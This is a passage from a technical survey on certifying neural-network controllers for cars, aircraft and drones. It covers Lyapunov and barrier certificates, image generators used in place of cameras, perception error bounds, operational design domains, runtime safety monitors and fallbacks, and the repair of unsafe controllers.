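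*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller and a Lyapunov function that both depend on operating parameters. It first removes counterexamples over all states and parameter values together, then enlarges the region.

The 2026 VNN-COMP includes proofs of this kind. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which a tool must prove the Lyapunov condition on random rings *c*₁ < *V*(*x*) < *c*₂ for networks trained by CT-BaB. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so the proofs hold for that substitute, not the original equations.

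### Bisection on the size of a fixed shape

An engineer can also fix the shape of the region in advance and search only for its size. *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* does this for its motor-driven link with a soft joint. The controller is a formula with coefficients learned from 80 measured steps, not a neural network.

The physical limits on angles and speeds form a box, but no controller can keep the state inside it. If the motor is at its largest angle and turning outwards at top speed, the angle exceeds its limit at the next step whatever the torque. The study therefore uses a smaller *template*, a shape with 68 flat faces. A simple linear controller would keep the state inside this shape if the system were linear. The study scales the template by a factor, looks for a controller that provably keeps the state inside the scaled template, and adjusts the factor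 by bisection.

For each face of the template, the proof must show that no state inside can cross it in one step. If the quantity to be bounded is convex, its maximum is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. Nonlinear terms can make the quantity nonconvex, in which case the method adds a quadratic term to restore convexity and requires a safety margin at each corner. Dividing the template into cells reduces the margin, because the quadratic term grows with distance from the cell's centre. Halving a cell's widths reduces the term at its corners to a quarter.

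| Proof | Largest factor | Share of the template's volume |
|---|---|---|
| Global bound on the nonlinear terms | 0.167 | 0.08% |
| Same quadratic term in all directions, no cells | 0.089 | 0.006% |
| Separate term for each direction, one cell | 0.445 | 4% |
| Same, 2 × 2 cells | 0.791 | 39% |
| Same, 4 × 4 cells | 0.891 | 63% |
| Same, 8 × 8 cells | 0.891 | 63% |

A better proof raised the factor from 0.089 to 0.445 without any partition. Finer cells then doubled the factor, but they stopped helping at 4 × 4. The limit at that point presumably came from the plant, the template or the form of the controller, rather than from the margin for the quadratic term. The study partitions only two of the four variables, the link's angle and speed, because only these enter the nonlinear terms.

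These factors assume no disturbances. In a three-variable example from the same study, eight cells certified a cube whose faces were 2.29 units from its centre. This distance fell to 1.78 with disturbances of up to 0.005 units per step, and to 1.37 with disturbances of up to 0.01.

### Comparison with maps made of boxes

A partition map can take almost any shape, but the shape of a sublevel set depends on the choice of *V*. Suppose a second variable *y* joins the one-variable example and follows *y*⁺ = *y*(0.5 + *y*²/4). Runs converge exactly when |*x*| is below 0.707 and |*y*| is below 1.414, so the true region is a rectangle. Three valid Lyapunov functions give three different regions:

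| *V* | Largest certified region | Share of the true region |
|---|---|---|
| *x*² + *y*² | circle | 39% |
| *x*² + *y*²/4 | ellipse | 79% |
| the larger of 2*x*² and *y*²/2 | rectangle | 100% |

With the first function, *V* stops falling at *x* = 0.707, *y* = 0, and this one point limits the region in every direction. A partition map would lose only the boxes around the border. Neural networks can represent functions like the one in the last row, which is a reason to learn *V* instead of using a fixed quadratic formula.

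Even a region certified with a learned *V* can leave out states where *V* falls. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a controller holds an iron ball at a set height, and the states where *V* falls extend beyond every sublevel set that the method can certify. The true region of attraction is probably larger than the certified one, as the paper concludes, but the falling *V* alone does not prove this, because a run from one of the extra states may later reach a state where *V* rises.

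The advantage of certificate functions is that their guarantees have no time limit. A drone in a certified sublevel set stays there for as long as its model remains accurate, whereas the ACAS Xu map of Clavière and colleagues followed each encounter for at most 20 seconds. In discrete time, however, the proof doesn't cover the moments between steps. A Lyapunov function also needs an equilibrium, which an aircraft passing an intruder does not have, so a barrier function fits that task better.

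The amounts of computation these methods need are hard to compare. A certificate needs a proof for only one step, but that proof has to cover every state in the region. CORA could handle a drone with 12 state variables because it followed one small starting box for a limited time. The neural Lyapunov results above cover systems with at most eight variables. Most of them also depend on training the controller together with *V*, so they give little evidence of how easily an existing controller could be certified. If the condition fails near the equilibrium, there may be no certified region at all, while a partition algorithm that is stopped early keeps every box it has proved.

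The two methods can also be combined. If forward analysis shows that every run from a box enters a certified invariant set without passing through a forbidden state, the box is safe for all time. In the two-variable example, the state *x* = 0.6, *y* = 1.2 lies well outside the circle, but its run enters the circle after three steps. An engineer could therefore add a small box around that state to the certified region without looking for a better *V*.

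## What the certified region assumes about the world

Every certified region belongs to a mathematical model, and the real machine is safe there only if the model covers everything the machine can do. Cai and colleagues write one step of their model as

*x*⁺ = *D*(*x*, *C*(*P*(*x*, *e*))),

where *x* is the state, *P* is the camera, *C* is the controller and *D* is the plant. The letter *e* stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as the weather. A proof covers every *x* in the region and every *e* that the model allows. It does not apply to the real system if *D* or *P* is wrong, if the controller acts too early or too late, or if the computer rounds numbers differently from the model.

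### Plant, timing and rounding

The braking map depends heavily on how quickly the car is assumed to slow with its brakes off. Akinwande and colleagues found that the car in the released model slows at 2.53 metres per second squared without braking, and that full braking adds 5.40. At 2.53, the car stops in time without braking from every state with *v*² < 5.06*d*, which is 39% of the domain. A rate of 2.53 is high for a car with its brakes off. If a real car slowed at only 0.5, the share would be 17%, and safety in the rest of the domain would depend on the network.

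The proofs cover 238 steps of each run, or 11.9 seconds. They need no assumption about what happens after that, because even a car travelling at 30 metres per second stops within 11.86 seconds when it brakes at the same constant rate of 2.53 metres per second squared.

An engineer can relax the assumption about the plant by adding a disturbance to the model, large enough to cover the differences between the model and the real machine. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes this approach. It also points out that most models assume controllers act at perfectly regular intervals, which real ones don't, and leaves irregular timing to future work. As with the toy controller, a small margin in the proof can allow for rounding errors.

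### An image generator in place of the camera

For a controller that sees through a camera, the hardest part to model is *P*, because nobody can write down every image that a camera might take of a car 5 metres ahead. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a trained image generator. Their aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a fixed formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. They proceeded as follows:

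1. Record 10,000 images in a flight simulator, at random positions and headings along 200 metres of one runway, and reduce each to 8 by 16 grey pixels.
2. Train a generator to produce an image for any given position and heading, while a second network learns to tell its images from the recorded ones. Two extra inputs, called *latent variables*, account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.
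3. Train a simpler network to imitate the generator, so that a verifier can handle it.
4. Connect this network's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs (position, heading and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels.
5. Divide position and heading into 128 intervals each, bound the steering angle in every cell for all values of the latent variables, and compute which cells can follow which.

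The map has position and heading on its axes, although the controller never receives either directly. It shows that the aircraft stays on the runway wherever it starts across the runway's width, if its heading error is small enough. From any start within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, the aircraft reaches an area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. Cai and colleagues later repeated the analysis with tighter bounds, which reduced this final area from 661 cells to 240.

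The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it with latent variables between −1 and 1, but used only the range from −0.8 to 0.8 in the proof, because images near the ends had visible defects. A generator whose images vary too little makes a proof easier but less useful. One of their simplified generators seemed to produce only images of the gaps between centre-line dashes, so a proof based on it would not have covered images with a dash. They noticed this by comparing its output with the recorded images, and used a different generator.

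Cai and colleagues extended the method to the braking car, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and four latent variables. At 20 commands per second, the resulting braking map has 2,669 of its 10,000 cells certified and 3,868 undecided. Their generator is specified to take latent variables from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four variables would fall in that range in about four out of a billion random draws, so the map allows for far less visual variation than the generator can produce.

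### Why slower control gave a fuller map

When Cai and colleagues lowered the control rate to 10 and then 5 commands per second, the car drove slightly worse. But the undecided share fell from 38.7% to 7.4% and then 3.5%, because the analysis rounded less often. Each time it rounds to whole cells, the analysis can place the car up to 0.6 metres closer to the obstacle than it really is. At 20 roundings per second, this can add as much as 12 metres of imaginary travel every second. Rounding can also cancel the car's loss of speed, because with its brakes off the car slows by only 0.13 metres per second in each 0.05-second step, which is less than half the height of a cell.

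Sorting the results by the time between roundings shows how little the control rate itself mattered:

| Time between roundings | Cells certified, 20 commands per second | 10 commands per second | 5 commands per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0 | | |
| 0.10 s | 384 | 390 | |
| 0.15 s | 2,669 | | |
| 0.20 s | | 2,892 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | | 5,739 | |
| 0.40 s | | | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | | | 6,035 |

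In rows that list two control rates, the counts are almost equal. At 20 commands per second, Cai and colleagues could not simply analyse more steps at once, because each step adds another copy of the generator and controller to the network being verified.

Coverage counts only the cells proved safe, but undecided cells may be safe too. The true number of safe cells is between 2,669 and 6,537 at 20 commands per second, between 5,739 and 6,479 at 10, and between 6,035 and 6,383 at 5. These ranges overlap, so the maps could not rank the three versions, even though coverage was more than twice as high at 5 commands per second as at 20. Akinwande and colleagues later proved 6,536 cells safe at 20 commands per second, which is more than either slower version can reach, so the version with the lowest coverage in the maps had the most safe cells.

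ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found the same effect for the taxiing aircraft. The certified share of the map was 90% at one command per second, 89% at two, 76% at ten and 0% at 100. At 100 commands per second, the aircraft moves sideways at most 2.5 centimetres between commands, while a cell is 17 centimetres wide.

ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues then modelled a controller that acts continuously. In each cell of the map, they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, so the time between roundings no longer depended on the control rate. They certified 84% of the map this way, but the result is not yet a proof, because existing verifiers could not determine whether the margin was large enough in about 80% of the cells and showed that the network exceeded it by about 5% in a few. When they widened the margin by 10%, they certified 83% of the map.

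### Carrying perception errors into the region

Safety can also be proved without an image generator if the error in the network's state estimates is bounded. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) models each estimate as the true state plus an error. It then computes the Hamilton-Jacobi value for the fixed controller, assuming the error always takes the worst value within its bounds.

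One study of a taxiing aircraft measured the network's errors on simulator images and chose limits that contained a given share of them. The certified region shrank as that share grew. For a start on the centre line with the correct heading, the proof succeeded with limits that contained up to 99.68% of the observed errors. It failed at 99.7%, although it succeeded at that level for controllers with different steering gains.

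The 99.68% is the share of individual errors that fall within the limits, not the probability that a run is safe. If the aircraft took one image per second for the 20 seconds of the analysis, and the errors were independent, about 6% of runs would include an error outside the limits. The proof would not cover those runs, though a single bad estimate would rarely steer the aircraft off the runway. Lin and colleagues note that the limits can always be made wide enough to contain every error that will occur in use, but nobody knows in advance how wide that is.

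Their second example, a rover that drives around obstacles, shows why the worst case matters. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each state on a grid, and these missed many of the states the analysis found unsafe. Random errors partly cancel out over a run, but an error that persists in one direction can steer the rover steadily off course. Real camera errors are likely to persist because the same shadow or glare stays in view from one image to the next.

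Using the same error limit everywhere is wasteful if the estimates are poor in only part of the state space. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, therefore compute a separate limit for each part:

1. Record complete runs of the closed loop, with the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Divide the state space into parts, and note the largest error in each part during each run.
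3. Use conformal inference to set a limit for each part, dividing the permitted 5% chance of an error outside the limits among the parts.
4. Compute the reachable sets, allowing any error within the limit that applies to the current state.

A new run then stays inside the computed sets with at least 95% probability. Dividing the state space has a drawback, because each part gets only a share of the remaining 5%. If 1,500 recorded runs all pass through every part, a single limit for the whole space can be the 75th-largest error, but if seven parts share the 5% equally, the limit for each part has to be the tenth-largest error in that part.

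*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill and estimates its position from blurred images. With seven parts, the reachable sets were 21% narrower in total than with the best time-varying limits, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2% of the time.

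The guarantee assumes that the plant model is exact and that new runs have the same controller, distribution of starting states and visual conditions as the recorded ones. The 95% is an average over all starting states, so if fewer than 5% of runs start in some part of the region, every run from there could break the error limits without contradicting the guarantee. A map needs limits that hold for each cell separately, which would take many more recorded runs.

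### From generated images to real ones

Neither Cai and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues can guarantee that a result proved with generated images holds for a real camera. Any argument for relying on a map built from such results in practice must therefore be based on measurements.

The most obvious measurement is how closely the generated images resemble recorded ones. For each recorded runway image, Katz and colleagues computed the distance to the nearest image that their generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues scored the braking generators for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The generator used for the map of 10,000 cells scored only 0.449. It reproduces the average brightness of a scene but not its structure, so even the complete map describes a car that is given poor images. Akinwande and colleagues' own generators, whose latent variables stand for physical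 conditions such as lighting, scored 0.713 for grey images and 0.823 for colour.

Similar images don't always lead to similar commands. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, trained image generators without latent variables, with and without a penalty for images that changed the controller's command. In the hill-climbing task, the penalty raised the image error from 0.0023 to 0.0029 but reduced the average command error from 0.248 to 0.018. With a much heavier penalty, the commands stayed accurate but the images became very inaccurate, so the generator fitted that one controller rather than the camera. Leaving out the latent variables made the computed bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a conventional generator. However, the generator then produces only one image per state, so the map does not cover variation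 in light or weather.

A proof based on generated images carries over to a real camera, even if the real images look different, as long as the plant model is right and every real image leads to a command that some generated image for the same state would also produce. An engineer could test the condition on commands by taking photographs from known states and running the controller on them. If 688 randomly sampled photographs all meet the condition, the tolerance rule gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of such photographs do.

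Even that would be weak evidence for whole runs. A car that brakes fully from top speed takes 76 images before it stops, so if 1% of images were exceptions, occurring independently, about half of such runs would contain at least one. Testing complete runs would be better. If every command complied in 688 random runs with a real camera, the same rule would cover at least 99% of runs, regardless of how the errors within a run are related.

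None of the camera studies above includes such a test. The taxiing images came from the X-Plane flight simulator and the braking images from the driving simulator CARLA. Geng, Li and colleagues compare their generator's images with "real" ones that are also simulated. A test with real photographs would cover only the conditions in which someone took them. For example, photographs taken only in the morning would not have revealed the afternoon failures that Fremont and colleagues found in TaxiNet. A monitor that detects unfamiliar images could help in conditions the photographs don't cover. Katz and colleagues leave other weather and times of day to future work.

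## Reporting the region, enforcing it in operation and repairing what lies outside

An engineer can report the same certified region in several forms, and most of them lose part of it. The idealised braking car with controller A, which always brakes fully, is safe from every start with *v*² < 16*d*. This is 69% of its domain:

| Form | Example | Usable share of the domain | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
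| Coverage figure | 69% | none, because it gives no locations | people comparing controllers |
| Coloured map | a diagram of distance against speed | 69%, as precisely as one can read it | engineers and regulators |
| List of boxes | about 6,800 of the 10,000 grid cells | 68% | computers |
| Formula | *v*² < 16*d* | 69% | computers, and people if it is short |
| Short rule | at least 20 m away and at most 17.8 m/s | 40% | drivers and operators |

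The rule in the last row is about the best possible with one distance limit and one speed limit, but it still excludes more than two fifths of the safe states. The limits also have to be rounded so that they don't admit unsafe states. Rounding the speed limit up to 17.9 metres per second would admit some, because the car needs 20.03 metres to stop at that speed.

A map works well for two variables. With six, the engineer has to fix four of them or give each point a single colour that summarises all the values those four can take. If a point is marked as certified only when every combination of the other four variables is certified, the map is reliable but may be almost empty. If one certified combination is enough, the map looks fuller, but an operator who relies on it can end up in an uncertified state.

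A list of boxes can cover any number of variables, and a computer can quickly find the right box with a search tree, but nobody can check a million boxes by reading them. A formula is compact, but many methods don't produce one, and only a computer can use a formula *V* < *c* in which *V* is a neural network. A short rule fits in a pilot's manual but can exclude many safe inputs. For example, the minimum speed that Bak and Tran proved for ACAS Xu rules out some slow encounters that are also safe. An operator can also put the rule in the manual and the list in the onboard computer.

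In any of these forms, the region means little without some further facts. For the completed braking map of Akinwande and colleagues, a full statement would look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Variables and units | distance to the obstacle, 0 to 60 m; speed, 0 to 30 m/s |
| Requirement | the car stops before the distance reaches zero |
| Time horizon | 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds |
| Assumptions | images from one trained generator; fixed braking rates; 20 commands per second |
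| Kind of guarantee | a proof for each certified cell; at least one simulated crash in each unsafe cell |
| Shares | 65.4% certified, 34.6% unsafe, none undecided |

If a report omits the time horizon, readers may mistake a proof that covers 20 seconds for one that covers the whole journey. If it omits the kind of guarantee, they can't tell a proved region from one estimated from samples. Readers also need the undecided share to tell a poor controller from a loose analysis.

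### Operational design domains

Developers of automated vehicles and aircraft already write down an *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions under which a system is meant to operate, which resembles a certified region. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, list possible parameters for AI components in aircraft, including altitude range, lighting, weather and a geofence (a boundary the aircraft must not cross). One of their examples allows operation only between 10 am and 2 pm.

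These are mostly operating parameters, not states of the machine. A car on a dry road in daylight can be well inside its ODD and still be unable to stop in time, for example if it is 20 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second. A certified region of distances and speeds therefore has to hold under every condition the ODD allows. If the ODD includes wet roads, the idealised car has to stay within the smaller wet-road region unless it can reliably tell that the road is dry.

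For road vehicles, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out a hierarchy of terms and a format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). It does not cover basic test procedures for the listed conditions or requirements for monitoring them, and it does not require anyone to compute where the system is safe. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025) adds examples and explains the grammar of ODD descriptions.

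In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) present what they call the first rigorous characterisation of operational design domains (ODDs) for machine learning in aviation. They contrast it with the practice for self-driving cars, whose developers build the ODD from traffic scenarios.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), calls for evidence that an AI-based system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask where the domain's boundaries are and what the system should not be used for. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, report that EASA's guidelines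 require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) and prove that the coverage has no critical gaps.

"Coverage" here seems to mean having evidence for every part of the domain, rather than the share of its volume that is certified safe. A certified region that leaves part of the domain undecided would not meet this requirement by itself. The developer would need other evidence for that part, or could declare a smaller domain that lies entirely inside the certified region.

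*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe the tools or processes for producing the evidence. A developer may therefore submit a computed region but does not have to.

Much of the European material on AI in aviation is still in preparation. Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation that may run with no person present. The comment period ended on 12 August. In November 2025, EASA also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this framework to individual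 fields of aviation.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, which EUROCAE (as ED-324) and SAE International (as ARP6983) are writing jointly, is also late. In August 2025, the two bodies were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. An analysis of its gaps for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the text a process standard, so it will probably govern how companies develop and approve such products rather than require them to compute a safe region.

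### When to switch to the fallback

According to Torens and Gupta, certification guidance requires supervising environmental conditions during operation. Light and weather change slowly, but a car's distance and speed can become dangerous within a second, so the machine's state must be checked much more often.

The usual design for this is the *Simplex architecture*. It combines a high-performance learned controller, a *monitor* that watches the system, a verified safe controller, and a mechanism that switches between the two (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*). The safe controller, or *fallback*, can be very simple. For the braking car, it applies the brakes fully.

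The hard part is choosing when to switch. At 20 metres per second, the idealised car needs 25 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks the state every half second and switches to the fallback if the obstacle is less than 25 metres away. At 30 metres the check passes, and the learned controller holds its speed. At the next check only 20 metres are left. The fallback brakes, but the car still hits the obstacle at 8.9 metres per second.

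The monitor may therefore leave the learned controller in charge only if the fallback could still stop the car in time after taking over at the next check, whatever the learned controller does until then. If the car can at most hold its speed, the limit is 25 + 10 = 35 metres. If it can also accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it could travel 10.6 metres in the half second and reach 22.5 metres per second, which raises the limit to 42.3 metres.

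This rule keeps the car safe even if the learned controller drives very badly. If the fallback can stop the car at one check, the rule ensures that it can also do so at the next. The guarantee depends on the region from which the fallback is safe, not on the learned controller's own certified region. The learned controller's map still shows where that controller could drive without supervision and gives an idea of how often the monitor would have to intervene.

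A map of safe starting states cannot replace the switching rule. Clavière and colleagues, who proposed a monitor based on their ACAS Xu map, mapped only the states at the moment the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. A second later the aircraft are closer together, and their new state isn't on the map. The monitor can check the map once, at the start of the encounter, and rely on the proof after that. But if the intruder then turns, which the proof assumes it won't, the map doesn't show what to do.

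A system can also pass its last chance to recover while a time-limited safety proof still holds. The water tank that lasts five steps from a level of 0.39 passes through levels of 0.38, 0.36, 0.32, 0.24 and 0.08 before it runs dry. Suppose the fallback opens the valve fully, which raises the level by 0.1 per step, but takes one step to respond. Switching to the fallback at 0.24 saves the tank, because the level falls to 0.08 and then rises, but switching at 0.08 is too late, even though the tank has stayed safe for all five steps the proof covers.

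The monitor also can't switch to the fallback whenever the state leaves the mapped region, because a run that starts in a certified box often leaves the box at once and the proof still covers it. Leaving the region is a sensible trigger if the region is invariant, since the state can then leave only if some assumption of the proof has failed. Even then, the region needs to be small enough that the fallback can recover from just outside it.

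### Monitors derived from proofs

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* uses it to derive a switching rule for a car that follows another in a single lane. The proof covers a *control envelope*, which describes the commands allowed in each state. The proof holds for unlimited time and allows the controller to react at irregular intervals no longer than *T*.

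The car in front may brake at any moment, at a rate of up to *B*. The following car can count on braking only at a lower rate *b*, because its brakes may not always deliver full power. Let *v* be the speed of the following car, *w* the speed of the car in front, *L* the length of a car and *g* the distance between the cars' positions. If the following car will not come to a stop before its next decision, it may choose the acceleration *a* when

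*v*²/(2*b*) + (*a*/*b* + 1)(*aT*²/2 + *vT*) + *L* < *g* + *w*²/(2*B*).

The first term is the braking distance from the current speed. The second adds the distance travelled before the next decision and the extra braking distance if the car has sped up by then. The right-hand side is the point where the car in front would stop if it braked as hard as it could.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, *B* is 5 and *b* is 3 metres per second squared, *T* is one second and *L* is 5 metres:

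| Command | Allowed if the distance is more than |
|---|---|
| Brake at 3 m/s² or harder | 65 m |
| Hold the speed | 95 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 152 m |

Between 65 and 95 metres, the car has to brake. Below 65 metres, even immediate braking may not prevent a collision, so the monitor must never let the car get that close at this speed.

A technique called *ModelPlex* turns the control envelope into a formula that a computer can check on every decision. The formula compares the values of the variables before and after the decision. In the study's simplest example, a car at position *p* must stay at positive positions and chooses a velocity *v* for at most *T* seconds. The formula requires that *p* + *Tv* > 0 and that the decision leaves the position unchanged and resets the clock. The proof covers any command that satisfies the formula, even one from a network that nobody has analysed.

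The study tests two ways of handling a forbidden command. A monitor replaces it with the fallback's command, which here is braking. A *shield* replaces it with the allowed command that the network ranks highest.

The monitor and the shield both worked well for a network trained in a simulator where the car in front rarely braked hard. In 1,000 test runs, the car in front made an emergency stop and the following car had weak brakes, but every run started in a state from which braking could still prevent a crash. The network alone crashed 996 times. With the monitor or the shield it never crashed, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. The shield left the network a little more freedom, as the shielded version held its speed in 6.3% of time steps and the monitored version never did.

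Before deployment, an engineer can use the same formula to check whether the network's command is allowed at every state in the proof's safe region. For this network, the verifier found 14,917 regions of forbidden commands in 3.6 hours. Simulations started in these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front braked hard. A network with no such regions could drive unmonitored, which is especially valuable where there is no obvious fallback.

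A monitor is reliable only if it models the fallback action accurately. In the simulator's default settings, the command "brake" lowers the car's target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 therefore speeds up to 15 when given this command. The study had to train networks with a setting in which the command acts directly on the car.

The simulator differed from the model in other ways. A shield of this kind normally checks whether the surroundings behave as the proof assumes, and stops intervening if they don't. Here this check would have disabled the shield in most of the state space, so the study reduced it to checking whether the state lies in the safe region. In tests of a second network, the following car crashed despite making an emergency stop 181 times in ordinary traffic and 40 times with a braking car ahead. These crashes disappeared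 when the simulation used smaller time steps. The tests therefore support the switching rule, but using it on a real road would require establishing that the brakes and the traffic match the model.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Proving a barrier function over the whole state space can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it only near the states the system visits. A six-variable grid with 100 points per variable has a trillion points, but checking a single run at a comparable spacing requires only about 100. Smith and colleagues relied on the same reduction when they enlarged a certified region during a drone race.

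Their monitor does not need access to the controller, only the limits on its commands. At each observation it does the following:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen look-ahead time.
2. If this set contains no unsafe state, let the system continue.
3. Otherwise, search between the current state and an unsafe one for the border of the region that the barrier function is supposed to protect.
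4. Check the barrier condition there. The barrier function is a ReLU network, so it is linear on each piece of the state space where every neuron keeps its sign, and the check on one piece is quick.
5. Continue with the neighbouring pieces inside the set, and trigger the fallback if one of them fails.

The look-ahead time has to be longer than the time the fallback needs. If observations arrive every ε seconds and the fallback needs *h* seconds, the monitor looks 2ε + *h* seconds ahead, because the computation may take one interval and its result has to stay valid for another. For the idealised car, which takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, observations every 0.1 seconds would require looking 2.7 seconds ahead.

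Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and must stay within its line of sight. The system has six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. They compared the monitor with a tool that tries to prove the barrier function for the whole state space:

| Barrier network | Proof for the whole space | Violations found in 323 runs, looking 4 s ahead | Looking 20 s ahead |
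|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | safe, 50 s | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | safe, 253 s | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | unsafe, 6 s | 5 | 181 |

The monitor found that the third barrier function was faulty, which the other tool had not established in two hours. Both faulty functions still passed in 318 of the 323 runs when the monitor looked only four seconds ahead, so a faulty function can be good enough locally. Looking further ahead finds more faults but also raises more unnecessary alarms, because the computed set grows to include states that the actual controller would never reach.

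A check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the control interval. But the guarantee requires every check to finish in time, so an operator would need to know the longest time as well as the average. Henzinger and colleagues expect checks to take longer near the border of the region, where there are more pieces to examine. They also acknowledge that the fallback may act too late if the system is already about to leave the region. A proof completed in advance avoids this problem, because any error in the certificate is found before the mission.

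### Repairing the controller

A monitor prevents the learned controller's mistakes from causing accidents but does not correct them. If the controller fails often, the fallback will be in control much of the time. Retraining may help, but it can change the controller's behaviour everywhere and introduce new failures. Blocking the last command before a failure is often useless, since the harmful decision may have come several steps earlier.

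*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents a method called ReachECO that uses the failed proof to find the right place for a change. It works on controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called *policy cells*, and give the same command everywhere in a cell. The study trains such controllers by gradient descent and then runs them as logic circuits. ReachECO proceeds as follows:

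1. Follow the reachable boxes forward from the starting set, cutting them at the borders of the policy cells.
2. If the command in a box could lead to a failure, look for another command that keeps the whole box safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a sequence of commands that avoids the failure. Keep going back until such a sequence exists.
4. Combine the requirements from all failures and choose one command per cell that meets them, staying close to the original controller.
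5. Resume the forward analysis at the first step that the changes affect.

Controller B, which brakes only in the last 10 metres, shows why the repair has to go back to earlier commands. Suppose it issues a command every half second and starts 60 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second. No command issued at 10 or 20 metres can prevent a collision, but braking at 30 metres can, so the repair changes the command there.

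The car then reaches 21 metres at 16 metres per second and 14 metres at 12 metres per second. Controller B would release the brakes at both points and the car would crash, so the repair changes these commands too. At 9 metres B brakes without the repair, and the car stops 5 metres before the obstacle. The repair leaves the commands at 60, 50 and 40 metres unchanged.

Different failures may require different commands in the same cell. ReachECO gives such conflicts to a constraint solver. If the solver finds no solution, ReachECO goes back further and looks for an earlier change. It also records states from which it has shown that no available command prevents a failure, so that it doesn't examine them again.

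The method ends with a proof that holds for unlimited time, if the reachable set stops growing, or for a fixed number of steps. If it cannot find a repair even by changing the first command, it returns "unknown". An exhaustive version finds a repair if some controller with the same cells and commands would pass the analysis, provided the constraint solver doesn't time out. The practical version tries fewer commands, so it can miss a repair.

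The first of three tests was a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The starting set covered about 96% of the states in which the car is closing in but could still avoid a collision. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. The table compares it with other methods for distances of up to 100 units. The "losing set" consists of the states from which a collision is unavoidable:

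| Method | Given the losing set? | Proved safe afterwards | Time (s) | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 | 8.2% |
| Retraining on failures, same kind of controller | yes | yes | 25 | 96.9% |
| Retraining on failures, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 | 47.8% |
| Local patch, ReLU network | yes | verifier could not handle it | 88 | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, with full braking as the only alternative | no | yes | 19 | 12.6% |
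| Retraining without a verifier, ReLU network | no | no | 47 | 41.4% |

The local patch changed less than ReachECO did, partly because the network it started from was already safer. ReachECO's changes lay close to the border of the losing set, even when it had to find that border itself. Repair also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so improving safety did not reduce performance here.

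Information about the losing set makes repairs much faster. For distances of up to 30 units, a repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO did not store losing states, 29 seconds when it did, and 3 seconds when it was given the exact losing set at the start. For most plants, nobody knows this set in advance.

In the second test, a spacecraft-docking task, ReachECO certified all three controllers as safe until docking. The controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulations needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

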